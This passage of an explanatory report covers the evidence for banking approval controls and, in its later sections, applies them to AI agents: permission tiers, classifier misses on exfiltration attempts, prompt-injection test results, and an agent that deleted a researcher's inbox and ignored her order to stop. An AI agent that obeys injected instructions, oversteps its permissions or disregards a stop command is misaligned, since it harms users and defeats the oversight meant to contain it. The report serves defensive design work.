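A forged order that a limit blocks causes no loss, so it does not appear in loss data. A bank whose limit stops fifty thefts looks the same in the data as one that faced no attempts. Most near misses are also absent, including Citigroup's $81 trillion entry, which cost the bank nothing.

The records also omit losses that banks don't bear. Arup's bank did not bear Arup's loss, and European customers bore most transfer-fraud losses themselves. If a new law makes banks refund victims, the banks' recorded fraud can rise even if criminals steal less. ORX's members cite such laws as one reason for the recent increase in fraud events.

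Loss data also leave out the cost of the controls. The trade publication PYMNTS surveyed financial institutions and found that they spent an average of $4.35 million on fraud prevention in 2026, or $2.27 for every dollar they lost to fraud. PYMNTS's *Scams Get Personal* puts the 2024 average at $1.67 million. Over those two years, losses barely changed, from 59 to 58 cents per $10,000 moved. The extra spending may still have prevented losses, which might have doubled without it. Loss data also omit the harm that delays cause customers, such as a house purchase that falls through while a bank checks a genuine payment. A bank has to measure that harm separately, by timing how long it holds genuine payments and asking customers how the wait affected them.

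Reported totals can also change because the number of institutions reporting changes. Nigerian banks' recorded fraud losses fell by 51% in 2025, but the number of institutions filing reports also fell, from 45 in mid-2024 to 34 at the end of 2025 (Komolafe, 2026, *Banks record 51% fall in fraud losses to N25.9 billion*). Much of the fraud may have been at the institutions that stopped reporting.

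The value of reported bank fraud in India rose 46% to ₹480 billion in the year to March 2026. According to Outlook Business' *Financial Institutions Report Over 10,000 Cases of Fraud Involving ₹48,000 Cr*, ₹302 billion of that came from 314 cases from earlier years that banks re-examined after a court ruling. Without them, the total would have been 46% lower than the previous year's, although that year's figure may include old cases too.

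### Why a quiet decade proves little

Suppose a bank suffers a large loss once every five years on average, and the losses are independent. The number of large losses in ten years then follows a Poisson distribution with a mean of two, so the chance of none is e⁻², or 13.5%. If the bank introduced an approval rule that had no effect, it would still have that chance of going a decade without a large loss.

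The table compares a useless rule with one that halves the risk.

| Large losses in ten years | Chance if the rule does nothing | Chance if the rule halves the risk |
|---|---|---|
| None | 13.5% | 36.8% |
| One | 27.1% | 36.8% |
| Two | 27.1% | 18.4% |
| Three or more | 32.3% | 8.0% |

A decade without large losses is 2.7 times as likely if the rule halves the risk as it is if the rule has no effect, so such a decade is weak evidence that the rule works. Even if the rule halves the risk, the bank still has about a one in four chance of two or more large losses in the decade.

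If years are independent and the true rate is *λ* losses a year, the chance of no losses in *n* years is e^(−*λn*), which falls to 5% when *λn* is about 3. After *n* years without a loss, the 95% upper bound on the yearly rate is therefore about 3/*n*. For ten years, the bound is 0.3 losses a year, or about one every three years. That is higher than the bank's starting rate of one loss every five years, so ten years without a loss can't rule out an increase in risk.

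A bank would need 300 years without a large loss to show that such losses come less than once a century. Pooling data helps, since ORX's 79 banks accumulate 300 years of experience in less than four. But a few of those banks will have large losses, and detecting an improvement then takes more data. Suppose a rule halved the rate of large losses from one per bank every five years. Researchers would need about 235 bank-years of data before the rule and as many after it to have an 80% chance of detecting the change. That is about 24 banks observed for a decade before and a decade after.

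The formula also assumes that losses are independent, which they are not. *U.S. Banking Sector Operational Losses and the Macroeconomic Environment* (Abdymomunov, Curti and Mihov, 2020) uses data that large American bank holding companies reported to their supervisors. The banks had more operational losses in bad economic times, mainly because very large losses became more frequent and more severe. Seventy-nine banks in the same recession therefore provide less information than 79 independent banks would. A bank that tightened its controls at the bottom of a recession would probably see its losses fall afterwards whether or not the controls worked.

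### When one loss outweighs the rest

Operational losses are heavy-tailed, meaning that a few very large ones make up most of the total. Société Générale's €4.9 billion loss equals more than a third of what all of ORX's member banks lost in 2024. The Association of Certified Fraud Examiners (ACFE) found the same pattern in its latest survey of frauds by employees and executives. The median fraud cost $104,000, but the average was over $1.4 million, according to Brady Ware's *2026 ACFE Fraud Report Insights*.

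Suppose, for example, that losses ten times as large are ten times as rare. Of 1,000 losses above €20,000, about 100 exceed €200,000, ten exceed €2 million and one exceeds €20 million. The 900 smallest losses add up to about €46 million, as do the next 90 and the next nine. The largest loss could be €25 million or €500 million, so the total could be about €163 million or €638 million. A control that prevented all 900 small losses would save about €46 million, but the saving would be hard to detect in yearly totals because the largest loss alone could change them by €475 million.

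Counting losses instead of adding them up avoids this problem, but it gives a €30,000 error the same weight as a €3 billion one. The two measures can also move in opposite directions. ORX found that publicly reported losses at financial firms in the last quarter of 2025 were less frequent than in the previous quarter but more severe, with almost twice as many above $100 million.

### Studies of controls and losses

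*The Determinants of Operational Risk in U.S. Financial Institutions* (Chernobai, Jorion and Yu, 2011) traces most of its sample of publicly reported losses from 1980 to 2005 to a breakdown of internal control. It also finds that the firms concerned tended to be younger and more complex.

The finding about breakdowns is weaker evidence about prevention than it seems. Investigators of a large loss will usually find a control that should have stopped it, so we also need to know how common the same weakness is among firms that had no such loss. Suppose 80% of firms with a loss had weak controls. If only 20% of the other firms did, a loss would be about 16 times as likely at a firm with weak controls. If 70% of the others did, it would be only 1.7 times as likely. Public data also over-represent losses that reached a court or a newspaper. And young, complex firms may lose more for reasons largely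 unrelated to their controls, such as rapid growth.

The Federal Reserve's supervisory data avoid some of this selection, because banks have to report losses that never become public. Research with American supervisory data has linked operational losses to supervisors' assessments of how well banks manage risk. But a supervisor who knows about a bank's large loss may lower its rating in response, so researchers have to use ratings that predate the losses. Even then, a rating covers all of a bank's risk management, and a bank with good approval procedures probably has good staff and software too.

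The ACFE's survey, *Occupational Fraud 2026*, comes closest to measuring individual controls. It covers 2,402 cases from 143 countries and territories and compares losses at organizations with and without a given control. Porte Brown's *New Report Sheds Light on Recent Fraud Trends* lists the five largest differences.

| Control | Difference in median loss |
|---|---|
| Management review | 55% lower |
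| Proactive data monitoring | 53% lower |
| Formal code of conduct | 50% lower |
| Surprise audits | 50% lower |
| Job rotation and mandatory vacations | 49% lower |

The ACFE says only that controls are "associated with" lower losses, although Porte Brown, an accountancy firm, calls these differences "reductions". The ACFE's wording is better because a code of conduct is unlikely to halve losses by itself, and firms that have one probably differ in other ways. If all five effects were causal and independent, a firm that adopted all five controls would cut its median loss by 97%, which also seems implausible.

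The survey includes only frauds that happened and were discovered, so it can't show whether a control prevents fraud. The median loss can also mislead about which controls are good. Suppose investigators find frauds of $50,000, $150,000 and $400,000, with a median of $150,000. Surprise audits then uncover two more, of $10,000 and $20,000. The median drops to $50,000, although the thieves took just as much. If dual approval had instead prevented the $50,000 fraud, the median of the remaining two would have risen to $275,000, making a useful control look harmful.

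The survey's figures on collusion bear more directly on maker-checker. In ACFE's *Reporte a las Naciones 2026* (2026), an edition from its Mexican chapter, the median loss was $55,000 with one perpetrator and $324,000 with three or more. Dual control forces a thief to find an accomplice, which presumably deters many thefts, but the figures suggest that thieves with accomplices can take far more. Another possible explanation is that large thefts need more people. Approvals are also limited because people can override existing controls, which the survey lists as a cause of fraud in 19% of cases, according to PBMares, another accountancy firm.

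In ACFE's *2024 Report to the Nations*, 82% of victims had changed their controls after a fraud. This makes simple before-and-after comparisons unreliable, because a firm that acts after an unusually bad year will probably have a better next year whatever it does.

### Why Basel dropped banks' own models

Supervisors once let large banks use their own loss models to decide how much capital to hold against operational risk. Banks had to estimate the loss they would exceed in only one year out of 1,000, usually from a few years of data. In a 2016 consultation, the Basel Committee objected that the models were too complex and that banks' different methods made the results hard to compare. The committee has since removed the models from its rules.

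The results varied so much because a small change in the assumed odds of large losses greatly changes the estimate of the rarest ones. Suppose a bank has had 20 losses above €1 million in ten years, and its analysts assume that the chance of any such loss exceeding *x* million euros is *x*^(−*α*). They would expect two losses above €10 million if *α* is 1, and about one if it is 1.25. As the table of large losses showed, a decade of data is too little to tell which is right. But the once-in-1,000-years loss is €2 billion if *α* is 1 and about €440 million if it is 1.25. Two banks with the same history could therefore hold very different amounts of capital, and both could defend their models.

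The committee's replacement starts from an amount, *B*, that depends on the bank's income and balance sheet. It multiplies *B* by a factor that depends on the bank's losses over the previous ten years:

Multiplier = ln(e − 1 + (*L*/*B*)^0.8)

Here *L* is 15 times the average yearly loss. Suppose a bank's *B* is €720 million and its losses average €48 million a year. *L* is then also €720 million, so the multiplier is 1 and the bank must hold €720 million in capital. If it suffers one additional loss of €1 billion, its average rises to €148 million a year, which raises the multiplier to 1.43 and the required capital to about €1.03 billion. Ten years later the loss drops out of the calculation and the requirement falls, even if the bank has made no improvements.

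Keeping loss history in the capital calculation gives banks a financial reason to reduce their losses. Loss history may also help predict future losses, since research on American banks has found that those with high past losses tend to have high losses later. Poor controls and a careless culture may persist for years, and neither appears on a balance sheet. This argument is strongest for frequent, medium-sized losses, which depend less on luck. For a loss of €1 billion, the multiplier may reflect bad luck as much as bad management. Banks also benefit from recording fewer losses, so supervisors have to check that they report them all.

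The committee lets each country's supervisors set the multiplier to 1 for all their banks, which removes loss history from the formula, though larger banks must still publish ten years of losses. Canada kept loss history in the formula, with a threshold of C$30,000, according to ORX's *Basel III SMA implementation tracker*.

### Designs that could measure more

A bank can learn much more about a control by testing it than by waiting for losses. The most direct test is to insert errors into the checkers' queue and count how many they catch. Swift's *Payment operational issues* describes a suitable error, in which the maker enters a $100,000 payment as $1,000,000 and the checker approves it. This test directly measures the share of bad operations that reviewers stop, unlike the approval rates that the FCA collected from change-approval boards.

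If checkers catch all of 300 planted errors, the 3/*n* rule puts the upper bound on their miss rate at about 1%. A bank could plant 300 errors in a few months, but it would need 300 years to collect as many annual loss figures. It could also test whether checkers are less careful under pressure. Swift, which sells an automated alternative, says that maker-checker is weaker near the daily cut-off for payments. The bank could test this by planting half the errors in the last hour before the cut-off and comparing the miss rates.

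Planted errors can also show how often two reviewers miss the same error. At the illustrative rates used for the Revlon payment, two reviewers would both miss about 23 of 2,000 planted errors, compared with five if their mistakes were independent. The test works only for mistakes that the testers think of, and nobody at Citibank would have planted the Revlon error without knowing about the three fields. The bank also needs a separate block to stop a planted payment from going out if everyone misses it.

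A bank with 40 payment offices could phase in a second approver, adding one at ten randomly chosen offices every three months. It would compare offices with and without a second approver in the same quarter, so that a recession or a new type of fraud would affect both groups. Large losses would still be too rare to compare, but small errors would be common enough. If one payment in 500 is wrong and a second approver catches half of these errors, every 100,000 payments would contain about 200 uncaught errors at offices without a second approver and 100 at offices with one. The bank would then have to judge whether someone who catches small errors also catches large ones.

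A change of threshold allows a similar comparison. Suppose a bank raises the amount that requires a second approver from $10,000 to $20,000 at half its offices. If errors increase there only among payments between $10,000 and $20,000, the second approver was probably preventing some errors. Payments outside that range got the same checks as before, so they show whether anything else changed. The bank should also check whether payments start to bunch just below $20,000, as Czech contracts did below their new thresholds, because bunching would make payments in that range no longer comparable.

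Unlike planted typing errors, simulated attacks test whether staff can be deceived. A tester could pose as the chief financial officer, as the fraudsters did at Arup, and see whether the clerk calls back. India's central bank has set up a platform where banks can practise responding to simulated cyberattacks, some modelled on real incidents. Such exercises are expensive, so a firm may run only 20 a year. Even if staff pass all 20, the true failure rate could be about 15%. Staff may also warn each other once they recognize the first test.

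Near-miss reports come from real operations and outnumber losses. They are most useful if staff record what prevented the harm. A payment blocked by a limit is evidence that the limit works, but if the payment went out and an honest recipient returned it, every control failed. However, a rise in reports may mean that staff are making more errors or only that they are more willing to admit them. Planted errors can also help estimate how many near misses go unreported. If checkers catch 40 planted errors but report only 10 as near misses, the true number of near misses is probably about four times the number reported.

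## How far the precedent carries over to AI agents

Developers of AI agents have copied much of tiered authorization. An agent may take some actions freely, needs a check for others, and is barred from a few. Coding agents, which write software and run commands on a programmer's computer, have the most developed tiers. Their developers have also tested how carefully people review an agent's requests, much as a bank could plant errors in its payment queue to see whether reviewers catch them.

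### Permission tiers in coding agents

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains how the AI company's coding agent, Claude Code, sorts actions. The agent can read files without approval. It can also edit files in its current project, because programmers can review and reverse those edits. Both kinds of action resemble the standard changes that IT departments authorize in advance. Most other actions, such as running commands or changing files elsewhere, go to a second AI model, called a classifier, which allows or blocks each one.

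Anthropic has since instructed the classifier never to approve certain actions, such as sending code or passwords to an outside destination. This rule is a weaker safeguard than a bank's hard block on large amounts, because the classifier first has to recognize what the action does. In an earlier test, it missed 5.7% of 1,000 simulated attempts to send data out.

Automatic checking is now the default on every plan, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026). Users can instead approve actions themselves or turn the checks off, but a project's own settings file cannot turn them off. Otherwise, a stranger could weaken a programmer's controls by sharing a project with the right settings, much as the prepaid-card thieves raised their own withdrawal limits.

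OpenAI's agent Codex works in a sandbox with limited access to files and the network. When Codex needs access beyond the sandbox, users can have the request sent to a separate reviewer agent instead of a person. OpenAI's *Running Codex safely* describes similar tiers for network access when the company's own staff use Codex. The agent can reach familiar addresses freely, cannot reach blocked ones, and needs approval for the rest.

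Other designs extend these tiers beyond coding. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (Huang and Zhou, 2026) sorts actions by how much damage they could do and whether they can be undone. In addition to the checks on individual actions, it caps spending and the number of requests. *AgenticOS* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) proposes an operating system that requires a person to confirm high-risk actions such as sending an email, deploying software or transferring money. A separate gateway holds the passwords instead of the agent and carries out approved actions, so an intruder who took over the agent could not copy credentials from it the way the thieves did at Bangladesh Bank.

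Cumulative limits are less developed. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) reviews 89 sources and names limits on the combined effect of many actions as one of the two main unsolved problems. Payments are easy to add up, but it is harder to define a total for an agent that makes a thousand permitted customer lookups, one at a time, and then puts all the results in a report.

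### Approvals tied to one exact action

*Approve What, Exactly?* (Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill, 2026) argues that an approval adds security only if someone who has taken over the agent cannot produce it and it states exactly what is being approved. If the agent writes the request itself, a hijacked agent can describe a payment to a thief as a payment to a supplier. Bybit's signers approved a false description of this kind.

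Kodathala and colleagues tested a card on which trusted software, not the agent, states what the action will do. With 15 language models as approvers, the card raised the share of attacks caught from 30% to 98%. The approvers also refused 16% of harmless requests that resembled attacks, mostly because of a flaw in the test materials. The test doesn't show whether people would read the card as carefully.

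Google's Agent Payments Protocol, announced in September 2025, records a customer's permission for a purchase in digitally signed statements called mandates, which the seller and the payment companies can check. A customer who is present signs the exact basket and price, which works like dynamic linking in European payments. A customer who will be away can sign conditions in advance, such as running shoes for under $120. The agent then chooses the shoes, so the signature does not show that the customer would have wanted that pair at that price.

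*From Intent to Execution Grant* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a stricter version for firms. Suppose an agent wants to pay a supplier $18,400. The gate first locks every detail of the payment, including the account number. It checks these details against the firm's permanent rules and its current ones, which may add conditions but can't relax the permanent rules. It also requires valid evidence, such as an approved invoice, and treats missing, expired or contradictory evidence as a failure. If everything passes, the gate can issue a grant that the payment system may use once, for that payment only, so the grant stops working if the agent then changes the account number.

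In each of 100 trials, Wu and colleagues' software received 32 simultaneous attempts to use the same grant, and exactly one succeeded. This protects against accidental repetition, which cost Knight Capital so much. But Wu and colleagues state that their design does not establish that the request matches what the person wanted, that the evidence is true, or that the agent has no other route to the money.

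### Formal proof as a gate

A still stricter gate would require a mathematical proof of safety. David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse and colleagues proposed this approach in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024). A world model describes mathematically how the AI system's actions affect its surroundings, and a safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier then proves that the system meets the specification according to the world model, or bounds the probability that it does not.

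A daily payment limit is simple enough that we can prove the gate enforces it. Let *S* be the total the agent has paid today, and let the specification be that *S* never exceeds $20,000. The gate allows a payment of *x* only if *S* + *x* is at most $20,000, and then adds *x* to *S*. Since *S* starts the day at zero and no allowed payment can take it above $20,000, no sequence of payments can break the limit. The proof has the same form as Clark and Wilson's argument for double-entry bookkeeping, and it requires no understanding of how the agent works.

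The proof holds only if the world model is right. If the bank processes two payments at once and both read the old value of *S*, the real total can exceed $20,000. The total can also exceed that limit if the agent can send money as a refund, which the model leaves out. The specification may also permit something harmful, such as paying $19,000 for goods that never arrived. The gate checks only what the firm has classified as a payment. If the firm treats changing a supplier's account number as routine editing, the proof does not cover that change, even though a thief could use it to redirect the money.

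Proof can cover much more than such limits only if someone can write an accurate enough world model. In *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) suggest proving limits on how much data an agent can upload, among other properties of networks and software. They expect AI-written code to make proofs easier to produce. Their paper discloses that one of them co-founded a company that sells tools for overseeing agents. The paper's examples seem achievable because engineers design networks and software and know their rules. Nobody has a comparable model of how a customer will react to an agent's email.

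### How people respond to permission prompts

Users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). As with change-approval boards, a high approval rate proves little by itself, because most requests are probably harmless. Users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents, so they do not approve everything. But a quarter of interactive sessions start with permission checks turned off.

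Anthropic also measured attention more directly. It hired 1,053 testers for a coding study and replaced one permission prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, rejected it. The classifier blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. Testers rejected about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

The testers had less reason to be careful than programmers at work, because they were using a test environment and had no projects of their own to lose. Anthropic also had an interest in the result, which it used to justify making the classifier the default. The classifier did worse on real cases in Anthropic's earlier test, where it missed 17% of 52 actions in which Claude Code had gone beyond what an employee wanted. With so few cases, the true rate could be from about 9% to 30%.

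The experiment also shows that a tired second checker may add little. People rejected only six of the 116 dangerous commands the classifier missed, so using both checks would have raised the share of dangerous commands caught from 89.0% to 89.6%. People would have caught about 16 of the 116 if their mistakes had been unrelated to the classifier's.

Fewer prompts may therefore be safer than more. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) reaches this result using a model of a reviewer who tires, not observations of people. As a rough illustration using Anthropic's figures, if a reviewer catches 17% of the harmful actions she sees when there are few prompts and 5% when there are many, she will catch more overall by reviewing only a selection, as long as it includes at least 30% of the harmful actions. This assumes that the larger number of prompts caused the lower catch rate.

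In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people from outside the software industry supervise a simulated assistant that took 18 actions in a day. Seven of those actions went beyond its task, such as reading private messages or buying a $25 airport lounge pass.

| Who decided | Share of the out-of-task actions that went ahead |
|---|---|
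| The participant, for every action | 40% |
| A model for routine actions, the participant for the rest | 46% |
| Standing rules that the participant had set beforehand | 60% |

The standing rules did badly because participants rarely used them to decide anything in advance. They could set each kind of action to "allow", "ask" or "never", and they chose "ask" 81% of the time. When the assistant then asked, they usually said yes. Yan added participants to this group after the original random assignment, which weakens the comparison. Some approvals were also reasonable. For example, most participants let the assistant call the airport to confirm a flight, and excluding that action lowers the 40% to 32%.

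People also approve commands whose effects they cannot see. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of problems with agents and files, and finds that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of these, users had let the agent proceed without asking. In 31, the prompt showed the command but not what it would do to the files.

Classifiers have the same difficulty. *Shall We Approve?* (2026) describes a test in which a user asked for a database update that also deleted three tables, and Claude Code's automatic check allowed it. The paper proposes running the command on an isolated copy first and reporting what changed. The report showed the database shrinking from 32 to 20 kilobytes, which was enough to justify a block. This whole check typically took about three seconds.

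Agents have already damaged live systems. Yan recounts that a safety researcher told an open-source agent to "confirm before acting", but it began deleting messages from her real inbox and did not stop when she told it to. Her instruction worked only if the agent followed it. If the mail system had imposed a gate by requiring her approval for each bulk deletion, the agent could not have skipped that step. If the mail system had kept deleted messages for 30 days, she could have restored them.

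### Where agents differ from clerks and traders

The most obvious difference is the number of requests. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) points out that oversight depends on reviewers keeping up with an agent's decisions, and that more agents mean more actions and messages to follow. If 20 agents each send 30 requests an hour and a careful review takes 20 seconds, the firm needs more than three people who do nothing else. Brokers handled a similar problem with automatic limits.

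Replacing human reviewers with AI agents undermines multi-party authorization, such as maker-checker. Gekker and colleagues explain that such controls work because reviewers know different things and make mostly unrelated mistakes. Agents trained on similar data are likely to miss the same problems, and the same malicious text may fool both the agent that proposes an action and the one that reviews it. Gekker and colleagues conclude that firms should not rely on agents reviewing each other as a main safeguard.

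The argument is sound, but it doesn't show that human reviewers are better. People can also make the same mistake, as Citibank's three reviewers did, and Anthropic's testers missed most of the dangerous commands. A firm should measure how often its reviewers miss the same errors, whether they are people or programs. It can also make an AI reviewer more independent by controlling what it sees. Anthropic hides Claude Code's explanations from the classifier so that they can't influence its decision. Société Générale's control staff, by contrast, relied on Kerviel's own explanations. The drawback of hiding information is that the classifier can't always distinguish a job number the agent found in a database from one it made up.

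An agent may also obey instructions hidden in the data it reads, an attack called prompt injection. A forged invoice can deceive a clerk, but she is unlikely to mistake text hidden in it for an order from her employer. Surapani and colleagues describe prompt injection as a way around authorization, because the agent follows an outsider's instructions using the user's authority. The bank still receives valid credentials, as it did at Arup. An injection that works once may work on every copy of the agent.

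Anthropic commissioned a test of 72 such attacks, each tried ten times. None succeeded against three recent Claude models with automatic checks, while 5.8% of attempts succeeded against an OpenAI model in Codex. OpenAI has since updated its reviewer. The ten attempts at each attack are not independent, so counting 72 cases is safer than counting 720. By the 3/*n* rule, the success rate for similar new attacks could still be as high as about 4%, and real attackers can keep trying until they find one that works.

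Many harmful actions have no dollar amount to cap. A firm can instead limit the number of records an agent deletes or the outside addresses it writes to, but software must first recognize those actions. Yan tested a model that sorts agents' tools into categories from their descriptions. When a simulated user banned one category, the model failed to block 14% of the tools in it and wrongly blocked 4% of the others. A dollar cap avoids these sorting errors once the firm knows that an action is a payment.

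Finally, an agent cannot lose a salary or go to prison. Dual control deters dishonest clerks partly because an accomplice would share the risk, but that risk does not deter a second agent. The firm has to assign responsibility to the people who set the agent's permissions. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), a study of software developers, found that the freedom they gave agents varied much more between developers than between kinds of work. It recommends that teams agree on permissions. A firm could also name one manager to answer for each agent's limits, as Britain requires for areas of a bank.

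### Where agents are easier to control

A spending cap in software applies regardless of the requester's rank or the payment's urgency. At Arup, the supposed sender's rank and the demand for secrecy made a call-back less likely. An agent that received the same message still could not exceed its cap. This advantage disappears if an employee who believes the message can raise the cap without anyone else's approval. It is also weaker for classifiers, because in most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had recognized the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented.

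A firm can keep a more complete record of an agent's actions than of a person's. If every action passes through one gateway, the gateway can log the exact command, the rule that applied and the result. The firm should store this log where the agent cannot change it. The log will not cover actions that bypass the gateway, and someone still has to follow up on what it shows.

Gates for agents are much easier to test than human checkers. A firm can run thousands of simulated cases overnight, and no employee can warn a colleague that a test is under way. *Agentic Behavior Engineering* (Song, 2026) recommends releasing an agent only if it follows its safety rules in every repeated trial, and retesting it after changes. If a gate stops all 3,000 different harmful actions in a test, its miss rate on similar actions is probably below 0.1%.

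Testers can miss the same dangers as the designers. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, helped Anthropic with this problem by keeping some of its simulated attacks secret. After Anthropic improved the classifier, the classifier caught about half of the secret attacks it had previously missed, but missed about 2% of those it had previously caught. A firm that retested only the failures would not notice these new misses.

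### An agent that pays invoices

A company that receives about 80 invoices a day might want an AI agent to pay them. The amounts below are illustrative, and each firm would set its own based on the losses it could bear.

| Action | Tier and cumulative limit | Independent check | Exception path |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draft a payment | Automatic; no money moves | None until payment | None needed |
| Pay a known supplier up to $2,000 | Automatic; at most $5,000 per supplier per week and $20,000 a day in total | Software compares the invoice with the order, the warehouse's delivery record and the supplier's stored account | Accounts staff handle anything that does not match |
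| Pay a known supplier more than $2,000 | One person approves, or two above $50,000; at most $250,000 a day in total | Approvers see the amount, payee and order on a screen the agent cannot alter | Two finance managers can raise the daily total for one day; an auditor reviews it the next morning |
| Add a supplier or change its account | One person approves; at most $10,000 to the new account in two weeks | Call-back to an independently obtained number | Two managers can raise the limit, but nobody can waive the call-back |
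| Delete a record | Automatic for up to 20 a day; the system keeps copies for 30 days | Weekly review of a sample | One person approves larger deletions |
| Change a limit or the log | The agent has no access | Two administrators approve, with a day's delay | Anyone in finance can lower a limit at once |

Suppose an invoice for $1,850 contains hidden text that tells the agent to use a different account. The agent obeys, but the software holds the payment because the account does not match the stored one. If the agent tries to change the stored account first, an employee calls the supplier and learns that the request is false. For an invoice of $18,400, an employee approves the payment and the gate issues a grant for that amount and account only.

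If 15% of invoices exceed $2,000, staff approve about 12 a day, which is few enough to read properly. If the automatic matching fails completely, the agent can lose at most $20,000 a day through small payments. With weekly reconciliation, losses could reach $100,000 over five working days. Daily reconciliation would cut that to about $20,000, if staff stopped the agent as soon as they found the problem.

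The software must also distinguish between finding no problem and failing to check. Song gives the example of an agent that assumes a facility has no capacity because its database did not respond. Citigroup's order system made a similar error when it used −1 for a missing price. If the invoice software can't reach the list of past payments, it should hold the invoice instead of recording that it found no duplicates.

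Some errors and fraud would still get through. A supplier could deliver 90 parts and be paid for 100 if a careless or dishonest warehouse worker recorded 100. A supplier's employee could confirm a false change of account when the company calls to check. If one AI model reads both the invoice and the delivery note, it could misread the same figure in both and report a match, so the warehouse should enter deliveries itself. A thief who knew the limits could stay below them for months by sending $1,900 invoices against small genuine orders.

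The gate would also miss a payment the agent never proposed. If the agent overlooked an invoice, no rule in the table would apply, and the company might learn of the mistake only when the supplier stopped delivering. To catch this, the company needs a daily list of unpaid invoices drawn from its own records, not the agent's.
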